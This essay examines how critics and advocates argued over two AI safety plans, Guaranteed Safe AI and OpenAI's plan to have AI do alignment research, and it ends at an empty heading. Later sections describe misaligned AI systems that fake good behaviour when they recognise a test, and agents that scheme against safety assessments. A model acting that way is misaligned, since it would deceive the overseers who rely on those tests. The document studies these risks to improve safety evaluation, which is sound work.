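The people in Soares's survey could say whether he had described their plans correctly. A description is harder to check when a plan has many authors who disagree about how much it can achieve. In May 2024, seventeen researchers published a plan called Guaranteed Safe AI. It builds on formal verification, in which people prove mathematically that a program meets a written specification. That August, Andrew Dickson published a critique arguing that such proofs could not deliver what the plan's advocates promised. Supporters replied that the plan did not include those promises, and both sides could quote real texts to support their reading.

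### A guarantee relative to a model

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, begin with the limits of testing. Testers can find examples of dangerous behaviour but cannot show that none remain. ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, and users got around its safety measures within a day of its release. The authors therefore want developers of very risky systems to provide a quantitative guarantee, which would need three components:

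- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which checks the system or its outputs against the specification and produces a proof, or a limit on the probability of failure

The AI system can remain a black box, as long as the verifier can check what it proposes to do.

Such a guarantee is relative to the world model, so it holds in reality only if the model does. The model need not be exact, though. Suppose an AI system controls the heater on a tank of liquid whose seal fails at 60 degrees. The liquid starts somewhere between 20 and 43 degrees, but the engineers' model specifies only that it is below 50. If the AI proposes to add at most 8 degrees, the verifier calculates that the result must be below 58 and approves. If the AI proposes to add 12, the verifier can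 establish only that the result will be below 62 and refuses, although the real tank would have reached 55 at most.

This model is a sound overapproximation, which means that it allows everything the real system can do and possibly more. Call the set of real possibilities R, the set that the model allows M, and the set of unsafe outcomes U:

If R ⊆ M and M ∩ U = ∅, then R ∩ U = ∅.

If the model covers every real possibility and none of the possibilities it covers is unsafe, nothing unsafe can happen. But the verifier also refuses some safe actions. If the model is not sound, the proof gives much less assurance. If the real tank could have reached 53 degrees, the approved 8-degree increase could have taken it to 61 and broken the seal.

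It is easy to make a model sound by making it vague. "Below 1,000 degrees" is sound too, but the verifier could never approve anything with it. Steve Omohundro, one of the seventeen authors, gives an example of how bounds become too loose. If x lies between 0 and 1, then x − x is always 0. A simple method that tracks only the range of each term allows the first x to be 0 while the second is 1, or the reverse, so it puts the answer between −1 and 1. Better methods avoid this particular mistake, but the looseness can grow very quickly in a large calculation.

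Dalrymple and colleagues also explain in a footnote what to conclude when the model itself may be wrong. Suppose the chance of an error in the model is at most ε at each step, and the verifier has proved that the system stays safe for n steps. The probability that it really stays safe is then at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is one in a thousand, that is about 90% over 100 steps and 37% over 1,000. A proof that nothing ever goes wrong in the model can therefore support only a weak guarantee about the world.

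### Dickson's objections

Dickson mainly argues that people can prove things about systems of symbols but not about physical machines. Engineers used a verification tool to check the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. They showed that bugs in the program would not make it fail, but they proved nothing about the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of the risk in place.

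He also thinks that most of the worrying threats are too complicated to model. To predict precisely how a new virus will affect people, he argues, researchers would have to simulate a human body over several years. One of the most advanced simulations of 2022 covered 20 minutes of the life of a single, unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Researchers would also need detailed data about that body. Google scientists spent years mapping a millionth of one brain, and the data took up 1.4 petabytes.

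Dickson expected AI to help people write proofs, but he doubted that anything short of superintelligence would help much with the modelling, and he thought superintelligence would come too late. His last objection is that a buyer with a correct proof about a DNA synthesis machine still doesn't know whether the machine on the bench is the one the proof describes.

These objections are precise. Dickson says that advocates will not soon produce a provably safe DNA synthesizer or a drone with a proof that it can't hurt anyone, and a working example would refute him. His weakest step is the claim that prediction requires simulation. Omohundro, who agreed with most of Dickson's specific comments, answered it with the example of a weight on a spring. For a weight of mass m moving at speed v, on a spring of stiffness k, at distance x from its rest position, the total energy E = ½mv² + ½kx² is constant.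 The weight can therefore never be further than √(2E/k) from its rest position, and we can know this without simulating its motion. Another commenter thought it very unlikely that anything as complicated as a brain would allow such shortcuts. Dickson therefore hasn't shown that modelling a body is hopeless, although Omohundro hasn't shown how to do it.

### Who promised zero failures?

The argument about accuracy began when Dickson wrote that advocates "are not, for the most part, talking about estimates" and believe in "strong proofs that can effectively guarantee failure rates of 0%" for complex AI software in the physical world. Agustín Martínez Suñe replied that he did not think this description was "accurate or fair". He pointed out that the specification can set an acceptable probability of harm, and that several kinds of verifier qualify under the 2024 paper, including some that calculate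 a probability without a formal proof.

He was right on both points. Dalrymple and colleagues' definition allows a limit on the probability of failure in place of a proof. Where that isn't achievable either, they accept an estimate of the limit that improves with more computation. Their model of good engineering is the modern bridge, which they say still fails, at a rate below 0.4% per decade. Dickson could have seen this, because later in his critique he quotes their proposal for DNA synthesis, which is to prove that the risk "remains below a conservatively specified bound".

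Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0 to level 10, and level 9 does include a proof that the probability of failure is 0 "(relative to the world model)". Leaving out that qualifier gives Dickson's version of the claim, and Dalrymple and colleagues sometimes leave it out too. They write of "DNA synthesizers that provably cannot synthesize certain pathogens" without mentioning a model or a probability.

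Two of the authors, Max Tegmark and Omohundro, had made stronger claims elsewhere. In the abstract of their earlier paper, *Provably safe systems* (2023), they called their approach "the only path which guarantees safe controlled AGI". In a talk called *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark said that a proof should do more than persuade a judge, and should show that the laws of physics rule out the harm. That is a claim of zero failures in the physical world. Omohundro was more careful when he replied to critics in 2024, and said that for systems that behave randomly, one can often prove only a limit on the probability of failure.

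Dickson's sentence is therefore wrong about the plan that seventeen people signed, but close to right about what Tegmark had said. "For the most part" is a claim about how many advocates held the strong view, but Dickson did not try to count them. He could have avoided the dispute by writing that Tegmark expects proofs that make harm physically impossible, that the 2024 paper requires only a limit on the risk, and that he himself doubts both.

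A second complaint about accuracy concerned DNA. Another commenter accused Dickson of inventing an impossibly grand version of the proposal, with simulated human bodies, and attacking that. The commenter pointed to the phrase "certain pathogens" and argued that a machine can refuse to make a particular list of viruses without a model of how the body works. This criticism is only partly fair, because the paper contains both versions. The passage Dickson quoted about a "conservatively specified bound" concerns harmful applications in general, which is a much larger task than checking a list. He was less careful about a footnote on missing biological data. He said the authors proposed no solution, but they do propose cautious statistical inference from observations, in a single sentence.

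### Which objections were misunderstandings?

Nora Ammann, another of the seventeen, published a long response to the critics in 2025. She was answering Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a software-testing tool with about a million users and had turned down an offer to co-author the 2024 paper. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) said that he liked formal verification but that many papers about it substantially over-claimed.

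Ammann concluded that some critiques came from misunderstanding and that others were reasonable disagreements. The only two she explicitly calls misunderstandings are that the plan promises 100% safety and that it tries to give a very advanced AI system the right goals. Her replies to the other objections show roughly which group she would put them in.

| Objection | Ammann's reply | Does the reply hold up? |
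| --- | --- | --- |
| The plan promises 100% safety | A misunderstanding | Yes for the 2024 paper, no for Tegmark's own claims |
| It claims to solve alignment completely | A misunderstanding; the plan contains a powerful system without changing its goals | Mostly |
| Nobody can prove anything useful about billions of model weights | Largely true, but the plan doesn't need it | Partly; the 2024 paper also discusses verifying neural networks |
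| It needs complete data about the world | Only exact predictions need that | Yes, but someone still has to justify the looser prediction |
| Nobody can build a good enough world model | Cautious models and AI assistance may be enough | A real disagreement |
| Nobody can specify safety | Specify narrower conditions that are easier to state | A real disagreement |
| AI will not help soon enough | AI tools are improving quickly | A real disagreement, on which there is now evidence |
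| The proof may not describe the actual machine | Cryptography can link them, if the hardware is trustworthy | A real disagreement about hardware |

Ammann also accuses critics of posing a false choice between complete certainty and mere estimates. Dickson does pose it. He says he would find the plan much more reasonable if its advocates wanted only rough failure rates, and he treats everything else as a promise of certainty. Ammann is right that this overlooks a third option, such as a proof that the tank's seal fails at most once in 10,000 runs if the model is right. But Dickson is right that this option still depends on an estimate, because anyone who applies the proof to a real tank has to say how likely the model is to be wrong. Engineers get that number from measurements and judgement, not from the proof, and this is what Dickson means by an estimate.

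Hatfield-Dodds had made a similar point in his talk, telling advocates that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" (2024) answers this objection by arguing that every safety method rests on assumptions about the world and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That makes the assumptions easier to criticise, though no more likely to be true.

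Ammann would add a monitor that compares the real system with the model's predictions and switches to a simpler backup when they diverge. Hatfield-Dodds called monitoring an excellent idea that would be "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". This objection applies to Tegmark's kind of guarantee but not to Ammann's, because someone who believes that a model has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong has a good reason to watch for the error.

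She also offered a way to rule out dangerous viruses without simulating a body. A verifier would compare every protein a virus makes with every protein on the surface of human cells, and check whether any pair could let the virus in. If none could, the virus cannot infect anyone. The method would also reject some useful gene therapies, just as the verifier in the tank example rejects some safe heating. It is far beyond current science, as Ammann says, but it is a good reply to the claim that only a full simulation would be enough. However, it does not settle whether DNA is harmless, because a check for viral infection would miss the second route Dickson had mentioned, in which somebody uses a gene-editing tool to insert a sequence into human cells.

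Ammann says the plan is a poor fit for chatbots, because natural language is too open, and a good fit for things like electrical grids and supply chains. Dickson had used chatbots that spread misinformation as one of his main examples, so a reader of her response might think he had criticized the plan over something outside its scope. But the 2024 authors said they were proposing strategies for "solving this problem in general", and their worked examples include household robots and a system that gives medical advice, though they warned that harmful advice would be hard to define. A critic reading them in August 2024 could reasonably have thought the plan covered chatbots. By 2025 Ammann was defending a narrower plan, and saying so would have been fairer to Dickson.

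### Modest and ambitious versions

Hatfield-Dodds complained about this kind of shift in his reply to Ammann. He said that advocates talk about closed, well-understood systems when they discuss whether the plan is feasible, but explain its importance by saying that current or near-future AI needs rigorous guarantees. He noted that the two claims often came from different people, but said this made the shift no less frustrating.

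When one person does this, philosophers call it a motte and bailey, after a castle whose owner uses the open land (the bailey) and retreats to the tower (the motte) when attacked. Accusing two people of it jointly is unfair, since each may hold a consistent view. But a reader who combines one advocate's case for the plan's importance with another's case for its feasibility ends up believing in a plan that neither has defended.

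Sometimes both versions do come from the same people. In *Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects*, Goldhaber and Omohundro cite the prospect of superhuman AI by 2028 or 2029 as a reason for their proposals. Their suggested projects include translating between proof languages and designing a lock. When Omohundro went on to discuss proving that voting systems follow their own rules, a commenter called this "a much lower level of ambition" and asked how it could be an alternative to pausing AI development. Omohundro replied that the low ambition was only for the first stage. That is a fair answer, because big projects do start with small ones. But success with a lock or a voting system would then be evidence about the first stage, and someone would still have to argue for the later ones.

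Some later advocates have given up the ambitious version. One of them, who writes a newsletter on Guaranteed Safe AI, renamed the newsletter in 2025 and explained why in the post *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety*. The writer now says that a proof closes the gap between a program and its specification but not the one between the specification and the world. This is very close to Dickson's first objection. The writer also blames earlier position papers for causing problems by suggesting otherwise, and reports that Omohundro would still rather try to close the second gap.

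A critic of a plan like this should attach each claim to a name and a date, and use the joint text when judging the joint plan. Tegmark's remark about the laws of physics is fair game in a critique of Tegmark. In a critique of all seventeen authors it makes a weak man. Supporters have a matching duty, and shouldn't answer a criticism of Tegmark by quoting the more cautious paper. (Plans that leave their details open, as OpenAI's plan to have AI do alignment research did, are hard to pin down for a different reason.)

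The most useful question is probably whether any single version of the plan is both feasible and important. Ammann's answer is that verified software and power grids would make it harder for a rogue AI system or a criminal to cause a disaster, even if nobody ever verifies a chatbot. She also says the plan is meant for AI systems that may be able to manipulate people's psychology. A commenter with some training in the field asked her what a sound overapproximation of human psychology would look like, and what share of valuable work would remain if the answer was to use such systems only on tasks with checkable solutions. An estimate of that share would do more to settle how important the plan is than more debate about the word "guaranteed".

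### A bet on a lock

Hatfield-Dodds found most of the projects on Goldhaber and Omohundro's list too vague to judge, but he liked the eighth, a "provably unpickable mechanical lock". He called it "a beautifully compact crux for the overall approach", because it needs a physical model, a specification of what counts as picking, and a proof. He offered to bet that nobody would try it, or that the attempt would fail. Omohundro declined, saying he didn't bet and had claimed only that such projects should happen. Ben Goldhaber accepted, staking $1,000 against $10,000 from Hatfield-Dodds, on these terms:

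- Hatfield-Dodds wins at the end of 2026 unless there is a formally verified design for a lock that nobody can pick mechanically, and someone has made at least three copies.
- If the locks exist, experts have until the end of 2027 to pick one. Hatfield-Dodds wins if they succeed, and Goldhaber wins if they make credible attempts and fail.
- The design must be public, and the proof must cover at least a thousand different keys.
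- If it is unclear whether anyone made the locks, or nobody makes a credible attempt to pick one, both men give half their stake to charity.

The stakes give some indication of how far apart they were. Leaving aside the charity clause, Hatfield-Dodds breaks even if he is right 10 times in 11, so he should be at least 91% confident. Goldhaber needs only a 9% chance of winning, so he could have taken the bet even if he thought the lock would probably fail.

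In early December 2026 there was no public sign of a verified lock, and Hatfield-Dodds looked set to win within weeks. Hackaday's *Defeating The [Works By Design]’s Unpickable Lock* (2026) covered the defeat of a lock that its maker had presented as unpickable, but nothing suggests anyone had formally verified it. Readers argued about whether "unpickable" means anything until you say how much effort the picker may use. The same difficulty had come up while the two men were settling the terms of their bet. One commenter asked them to define picking in advance, and another replied that finding a good definition was a large part of the work the bet was meant to test.

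The bet made a vague disagreement precise and set a date for settling it. But the outcome depends both on whether such a lock is possible and on whether anyone tries to make one. If Hatfield-Dodds wins because nobody tried, his forecast will have been right, but nobody will have learned much about the plan. He had offered to discuss a bet that would count only if somebody registered an attempt, which would have been a better test.

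### What the evidence showed by late 2026

Hatfield-Dodds had also called the plan "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration project. Someone replied that the 2024 paper was less than a year old and that ARIA, a British government research agency, was funding suitable tests. The agency's Safeguarded AI programme, which David Dalrymple led, was the obvious place to look for a demonstration. In version 2.0 of the programme's thesis, Ammann recalls that the programme originally aimed to demonstrate real economic benefits from frontier AI in safety-critical fields.

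The programme changed course before it got that far. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) announced that it would stop investing in specialised AI systems and build a broader set of mathematical tools for others to use. The agency attributed the change to general AI systems improving faster than expected. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists as cancelled the part of the programme that would have developed a general-purpose workflow. ARIA now plans to apply the tools to cybersecurity. ARIA (2026) reported that Ammann had taken over from Dalrymple.

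The agency says it still believes in the original vision, and the pivot doesn't prove the vision was wrong. But the agency moved the money to software security, where the critics had doubted the plan least, so one of the best-funded tests of the ambitious version did not take place.

Automated proofs about software have meanwhile improved a lot. Tegmark (2025), in another talk called *Provably Safe AI*, reported that the success rate for automatic verification had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. AI systems that had to write a program together with its proof succeeded 82% of the time in Dafny, a language designed for verification, and 27% of the time in Lean, which mathematicians also use. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Anthropic described how its model Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. Claude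 also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs were 180 million lines long, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). No person could read that much, but a program of a few hundred lines can check the proofs.

These results count against one of Dickson's five objections. He predicted that AI would not give major help against significant threats until superintelligence, if ever, but for cyberattacks that help came sooner. Goldhaber and Omohundro did better in August 2024, when they relayed the view that AI would prove theorems like someone with a PhD in about two years. Hatfield-Dodds's word "vaporware" no longer fits the software part of the plan. But neither critic had doubted that part much. Dickson expected AI to help with proofs, and Hatfield-Dodds was "broadly a fan" of using AI to write verified software, but did not consider it a substitute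 for work on AI safety.

There are early signs of progress on hardware as well. Hatfield-Dodds had offered to bet against a library of machine-learning methods with useful proven bounds, partly because the chips that run AI models are hard to describe exactly. Fonseca, in *Full-stack verification is the new trend*, mentions a company working on one piece of what such a library would need. It is writing a formal description of the low-level language of NVIDIA's chips so that it can prove programs for them correct.

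The proofs are much less help in answering the objections about specifications. Symbolic Software (2026) reported three bugs in a formally verified cryptography library. Two were in the mathematical specification, so a program could have matched it perfectly and still been wrong. This is Symbolic Software's side of a public quarrel with the library's developers, who had said that nobody had found a bug in the verified code. If it is right, experts made mistakes in specifying an encryption method, which is a purely mathematical object.

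Harm to people is much harder to specify. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that harm is a vague idea with disputed borderline cases, and that whether advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the person who receives it. Developers could use a measurable substitute, such as the number of reported injuries, but a capable AI system trying to satisfy that measure may find ways to keep the number low while people still get hurt. Faster proofs don't help with this, because a verifier only checks a plan against the specification it is given.

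Hatfield-Dodds suggested an exercise that shows the difficulty. It is to write a world model and a specification for a biology laboratory that would block dangerous outcomes without blocking the research of Kevin Esvelt, a biologist known for work on genes engineered to spread through wild populations. A test of the plan's harder half could start with this exercise, after which biologists could spend a year trying to get dangerous experiments past the specification. They could then publish how many it let through and how many legitimate experiments it blocked.

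## OpenAI's plan to have AI do alignment research: criticising a plan with open details

Critics of Guaranteed Safe AI faced several authors who claimed different things. OpenAI's 2022 alignment plan had one official text, and its critics mostly agreed on what it said. They struggled with the details OpenAI had left open, including how capable the AI would be, how much of the research it would do, and how anyone would decide that its work was good enough to rely on.

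### What OpenAI proposed

OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), by Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu, describes three kinds of work. The first is training AI systems on human feedback to give answers people prefer. OpenAI had already done this with InstructGPT, a version of its GPT-3 language model, and people preferred its answers to those of a model 100 times larger. OpenAI did not expect this to be enough for AGI. As with the imaginary rating plan, people can reward only what they can judge, and a model might learn to tell them what they want to hear.

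The second kind of work is training AI systems to help people judge. One OpenAI model wrote critical comments on summaries, and people given the comments found 50% more flaws on average.

The third is having AI systems do alignment research. OpenAI said nobody knew of a solution that would keep working however capable AI became, and that finding one was probably very hard. It aimed instead to build a system that could do alignment research faster and better than people. Human researchers would gradually move from producing research to reviewing it. The plan depends on the premise, which OpenAI stated openly, that "evaluating alignment research is substantially easier than producing it". OpenAI also thought that a research system could be narrower than AGI, and therefore easier to align.

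OpenAI listed five limitations of its own plan. One was that AI helpers might amplify subtle biases in the evaluation. Another was that even the least capable models that could help with alignment research might already be too dangerous if not properly aligned. In that case, the company would not get much help from them.

### A challenge to criticise first and compare later

Around the start of December 2022, Yudkowsky and Soares responded in *A challenge for AGI organizations, and a challenge for readers*, a post their colleague Rob Bensinger wrote up. They disagreed with OpenAI's approach but praised the company for having a plan and publishing it, and they challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to do the same. They said they might write up their own criticisms at some point, but asked readers to go first because they wanted "unanchored thoughts", meaning thoughts that didn't start from someone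 else's list. If readers found all the important problems, Yudkowsky and Soares would not need to add their own criticisms.

Independent lists are useful because the overlap between them gives some idea of how much everyone has missed. Suppose one critic finds 8 flaws in a plan, another finds 6, and 4 flaws are on both lists. The first critic has found 4 of the second critic's 6, or two thirds. If that is the first critic's usual rate, then 8 flaws are about two thirds of the total:

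N ≈ (8 × 6) / 4 = 12

The two critics have found 10 different flaws between them, so about two are still missing. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way. But if the second critic had read the first list and repeated 6 items from it, the same calculation would give a total of 8, and there would seem to be nothing left to find. The method is rough even when the critics are independent, because they will all find the obvious flaws and miss the subtle ones.

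Few people in that forum could have been fully independent, because many had been reading MIRI's arguments for years. Yudkowsky therefore asked them to say which points they had heard from someone at MIRI. One commenter, who spent about two hours on a 13-point reply, said that three points were their own, three were "pretty much direct ripoffs of MIRI arguments", and the other seven were of unclear origin. Readers could then avoid counting a MIRI argument twice.

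The commenter's main objection was that OpenAI relied on assumptions without a way to notice if they were false. For example, the company seemed to assume it could hold back its next model until it had finished the alignment work on the current one. The commenter wanted OpenAI to state each assumption, publish predictions that would test it, and arrange to change course if the predictions failed. Without that, OpenAI had only a "meta-plan", which the commenter paraphrased as admitting that alignment seems hard, building an AI "to make us smarter", and trying again. The paraphrase is blunt and leaves out the work OpenAI was already doing on feedback and evaluation. But the commenter labelled it a paraphrase and asked OpenAI whether it was literally true, which gave the company an easy way to correct it.

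One of the 13 points was wrong as written. The commenter had argued that if there was enough time to solve alignment while everyone used AI assistants for everything, there would also be enough time without the assistants. Another reader pointed out that assistants might speed up alignment research more than other AI research, in which case there might be enough time only with them. The commenter agreed and reworded the claim.

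The writer of *My thoughts on OpenAI's alignment plan*, posted on 30 December, took about a week. This critic listed six things that would have to happen for the plan to prevent a catastrophe, and rated how well OpenAI had covered each of them:

| Step | Coverage in OpenAI's posts |
| --- | --- |
| Build an AI assistant that can help with alignment research | Adequate |
| Use it mainly for alignment, and slow other research if necessary | Inadequate |
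| Evaluate the alignment strategies it proposes | Unclear |
| Decide when it is safe to build a more powerful one | Unaddressed |
| Use AI to end the period of greatest danger | Unaddressed |
| Work out what future people want, and use AI to reach it | Unaddressed |

The critic quoted OpenAI's words throughout and listed eleven points of agreement before any disagreements, much as Rapoport's rules recommend. The ratings are precise enough to dispute, and OpenAI could fairly have disputed the last one, because it had said that questions such as whose values an AI should follow were important but outside the scope of its post. The problem in the fourth row is harder to excuse, because a plan to build a series of increasingly powerful research assistants needs some rule for when to build the next one.

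### Leike's answer

Leike thanked the people who had replied to the challenge and said he would be "very excited to see more critiques". He pointed them to his longer defence, *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). He did not expect it to persuade most of them, but he thought it would give them more to criticise.

Much of the defence concerns the premise that judging research is easier than doing it. Leike's best evidence came from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Writing a paper for it takes over 1,000 hours, and reviewing one takes about 12. Yet when two committees judged the same papers, they agreed 77% of the time on whether to accept them. He called this "incredibly high". It is less impressive beside what chance would produce. Two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers, which is roughly the conference's usual rate, would agree on

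(¼ × ¼) + (¾ × ¾) = 62.5%

of them. The reviewers were clearly detecting something, but agreement between reviewers does not show that they were right. They may share the same blind spots.

Leike said that his examples did not prove the premise for alignment research, and that work designed to fool a reviewer may be much harder to judge than ordinary work. He also wrote that alignment researchers largely disagree about whether any piece of conceptual work is real progress. In the comments on *Why I'm optimistic about OpenAI's alignment approach*, a forum post linking to his defence, someone asked about the philosophical parts of alignment. Leike replied that he was less optimistic there, and was not sure that evaluation was always easier than generation in philosophy. An AI could write a persuasive manifesto that is very hard to refute. These concessions narrow the premise to technical work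 with results that people can check, though Leike thought the list of new philosophical problems that had to be solved might be short.

He also put the burden of proof on developers, who must always show that a new system is sufficiently aligned.

### Strong when useful, weak when dangerous

Yudkowsky complains that people whose plans have open details imagine a strong AI when told the AI would be useless, and a weak one when told it would be dangerous. Each answer may be true of the AI they have in mind at that moment, but they never have to describe a single system that is both useful and safe.

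The error is easy to see if we call the AI's level of capability c. The planner has shown that

some c is useful, and some c is safe

but the plan needs

some c that is both useful and safe.

The plan can work only if AI, as it grows more capable, becomes useful for alignment research before it becomes too dangerous to use.

OpenAI listed this problem as one of five limitations, so a critic who accused the company of overlooking it would be misdescribing the plan. Merely repeating the limitation would be accurate but would add nothing. To be useful, a critic would need to offer some reason to think that u is above s, or a way to find out whether it is.

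A commenter in the discussion of Leike's defence did better by distinguishing two versions of the plan. In one, AI assists alignment researchers, as Google Docs does. The commenter accepted that this was safe but said nobody would call a 20% gain in productivity a plan for solving alignment. In the other, AI does the research itself, which the commenter thought required the kind of strategic reasoning about how to reach goals that makes AI dangerous. Leike had argued both that much weaker systems could help, which fits the first version, and that companies would be able to turn computing power into alignment research at will, which fits only the second.

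Leike suggested asking how much of that reasoning an AI would need in order to do 95% or 99% of the alignment work. His example was a system that only proves theorems. It might have learned to plan its proofs, but its goals would not extend beyond the current theorem. This reply is useful because it describes a particular system, so people can ask how much that system would help and how dangerous it would be. OpenAI settled another detail in July 2023, when it said it was aiming for an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability.

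### What a critic can fairly do

The easiest response is to ask for the missing details, as both long replies to the challenge did. An unanswered question does not refute the plan, because the planner may have a good answer or may reasonably be waiting for more evidence. But until there is an answer, supporters cannot count that part of the plan in its favour.

If the planner will not choose a version, a critic can choose some and criticise each separately, as the commenter did with the assisting and doing versions. This is fair as long as the versions cover everything the planner might plausibly mean, but it is slow. Yudkowsky's 2018 objections to Paul Christiano's approach were long and complicated partly because he had to address several possible versions, and he thought each would fail for a different reason. A planner who left the choice open has little reason to complain about the length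 of such a critique.

The most ambitious response is to show that every version fails, which requires finding something that they all share. Another reply to Bensinger's post tried this. It argued that developers can choose between AI systems only by looking at how they behave, and that an intelligent system which knows it is being tested will behave well whatever its real goals are. In the terms of probability theory, good behaviour changes the odds that a system is aligned by this factor:

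P(behaves well | aligned) / P(behaves well | not aligned)

If a misaligned system is certain to fake good behaviour, both probabilities are 1, so their ratio is also 1. The odds then stay the same however many tests the system passes.

This objection is admirably precise, but it does not cover every version of the plan. It assumes that the system is capable enough to recognise the test and fake its way through. Another commenter had the impression that OpenAI expected a model to become a useful research assistant well before it could do that. The objection also assumes that behaviour is the only evidence available, so a reliable way to read a model's goals from its internal workings would answer it. It is best read as an argument about systems above a certain level of capability, and OpenAI would still need to know where that level is.

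### Who owes the reading?

A plan can be hard to criticise because it leaves out details or because it is longer than most critics will read. In the comments under a post by Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, someone said that large, important projects should have a roadmap and that Shah's looked extremely vague. Shah disagreed that large projects work like that. He added that he had linked to a paper of over 100 pages on the risks and what to do about them, and that nobody outside the company seemed to care much whether it was consistent or likely to work.

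The commenter had not read the paper and did not expect to find an answer in it. They had asked an AI model to summarize it, and the summary contained little about superintelligence, which worried them. They asked Shah whether another document covered that subject, or whether the summary was wrong in a way that he, as an author, could point out more easily. Shah replied that the summary was sometimes wrong, sometimes correct but irrelevant, and occasionally correct and not misleading. He did not list the mistakes, but he recommended the paper's 10-page executive summary or its section on misalignment, and named the most relevant part of that section.

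The commenter was right that an author can usually find an error faster than a newcomer, but an author has many critics. If 50 people each send Shah an AI summary and each takes him 20 minutes to correct, he will spend about 17 hours on corrections. Each critic could have read ten pages in less than an hour.

How much of a paper a critic has to read depends on what they want to say. They can ask "Where do you deal with superintelligence?" after reading very little. But "You have no plan for superintelligence" is a claim about the whole paper, so before making it they should at least read the parts most likely to contradict it. An AI summary can help them find those parts, but summaries leave most things out, so a topic's absence from one is poor evidence that the paper doesn't cover it.

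Authors have duties too. Nobody can read 100 pages by every research group before forming an opinion, and an author who replies only "it's in the paper" makes criticism too much work. Shah did what was needed when he pointed to a section, though he could have done it in his first reply. He could also have corrected one of the summary's errors as an example, so that other readers knew how much to distrust the summary.

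Shah and the commenter also used the word "plan" differently. The commenter offered to bet at 10 to 1 that projects like the Apollo programme had a roadmap early on, and defined a roadmap as a set of core technical problems with plausible solutions to try. Shah said his paper contained a roadmap by this standard, but people in AI safety usually mean something quite different by a plan. Much of the argument might have been unnecessary if the commenter had given the definition at the start.

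### A more exact objection to automated alignment

People had worried about AI-written alignment research before OpenAI published its plan. In the discussion under *A minimal viable product for alignment*, which linked to an earlier post by Leike, one commenter argued that selecting strategies because they look promising to a human reviewer also selects strategies that fool the reviewer. This is a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being reliable once people optimise for it. Someone replied that it was very unclear how big a problem this would be for alignment research, and neither of them had a way to settle the question.

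Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), all four at Britain's AI Security Institute, made the worry much more specific in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*. They filled in the open details by writing their own version of the plan. In their version, each generation of AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) helps people to study the next generation. This research produces an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next generation is not scheming (secretly pursuing a goal of its own). If the probability is high enough, the developer deploys the new agents, which start work on their successors.

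The paper says that its version of the plan was inspired by proposals from Leike and others but differs from them, and it thanks Leike for reviewing and discussing the work. It assumes that the first agents are not scheming, which excludes the danger most of the 2022 critics had stressed. It argues that the plan could still go badly wrong, because alignment research involves many tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. People can check a proof or a piece of code fairly reliably, but they find it much harder to check a conclusion about what an experiment on one model implies for the next.

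One part of their objection concerns proxies, the substitutes that researchers measure when they cannot measure safety itself. Nobody can safely test a powerful AI by giving it the chance to do serious harm, so researchers have to rely on proxies such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and then judge how much the results mean.

Another part concerns correlated evidence. Suppose agents write ten papers, and each reports a test that the next model has passed. For illustration, say that a safe model always passes, that a scheming model passes any one test half the time, and that before the tests the two possibilities were equally likely. If the tests are independent, a scheming model passes all ten with probability (½)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, and the chance that the model is scheming falls to about 0.1%. But suppose all ten tests rely on the same theory of how models behave, which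 has a 10% chance of being wrong, and that a scheming model passes every test if it is. A scheming model then passes all ten at least 10% of the time, and the chance that the model is scheming is at least

0.1 / (1 + 0.1) ≈ 9%

That is about 90 times the first estimate, even though each individual test can be as reliable as before. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI research to be more correlated than human research, because copies of the same model share their training and therefore make many of the same mistakes.

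They also expect the mistakes to be harder to spot. Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. Their example is an agent that puts a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", so the model can tell from the name that it is being tested for scheming.

All this gets worse because agents can produce far more research than people can. There are more errors in total, and reviewers have less time for each paper. Reviewers also have more connections between papers to consider. Ten papers form 45 pairs that might share a hidden assumption, and 1,000 papers form 499,500. Some dependencies involve whole groups of papers and do not show up in any pair.

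Bowkis and colleagues propose experiments on several of these points, though they do not say what results would change their minds. These results would count against them:

| Part of the objection | What would count against it |
| --- | --- |
| Proxies are a poor guide to safety | Researchers plant hidden goals in some models, and the usual safety tests pick out those models, including as the models become more capable |
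| People and agents will misjudge correlated evidence | Agents give accurate probabilities for sets of linked events whose outcomes are known |
| Errors in AI research are harder to spot | Reviewers catch as many errors in agents' papers as in human papers of similar difficulty |
| Volume hides errors | Reviewers catch the same share of errors as the number of papers grows, or a few papers prove enough to support the same conclusion |

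The claim about errors is the easiest to test because it compares two things that people can already measure. The claim about proxies is the hardest, because a goal that researchers planted may be easier to find than one that arose by itself, and nobody can run the test on a superhuman model in advance. The overall conclusion is harder to refute than any of its parts, because it is only that the plan "could" produce misleading assessments. One encouraging experiment would not refute that, but it should make readers think the failure less likely.

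Leike's 2022 defence contains a partial answer. He said people would have to mistrust an AI's research and discard anything they could not rigorously evaluate. This rule works if reviewers know when they cannot evaluate something. Bowkis and colleagues worry about research that reviewers wrongly think they have evaluated, which reviewers following the rule would not discard.

### Research agents in late 2026

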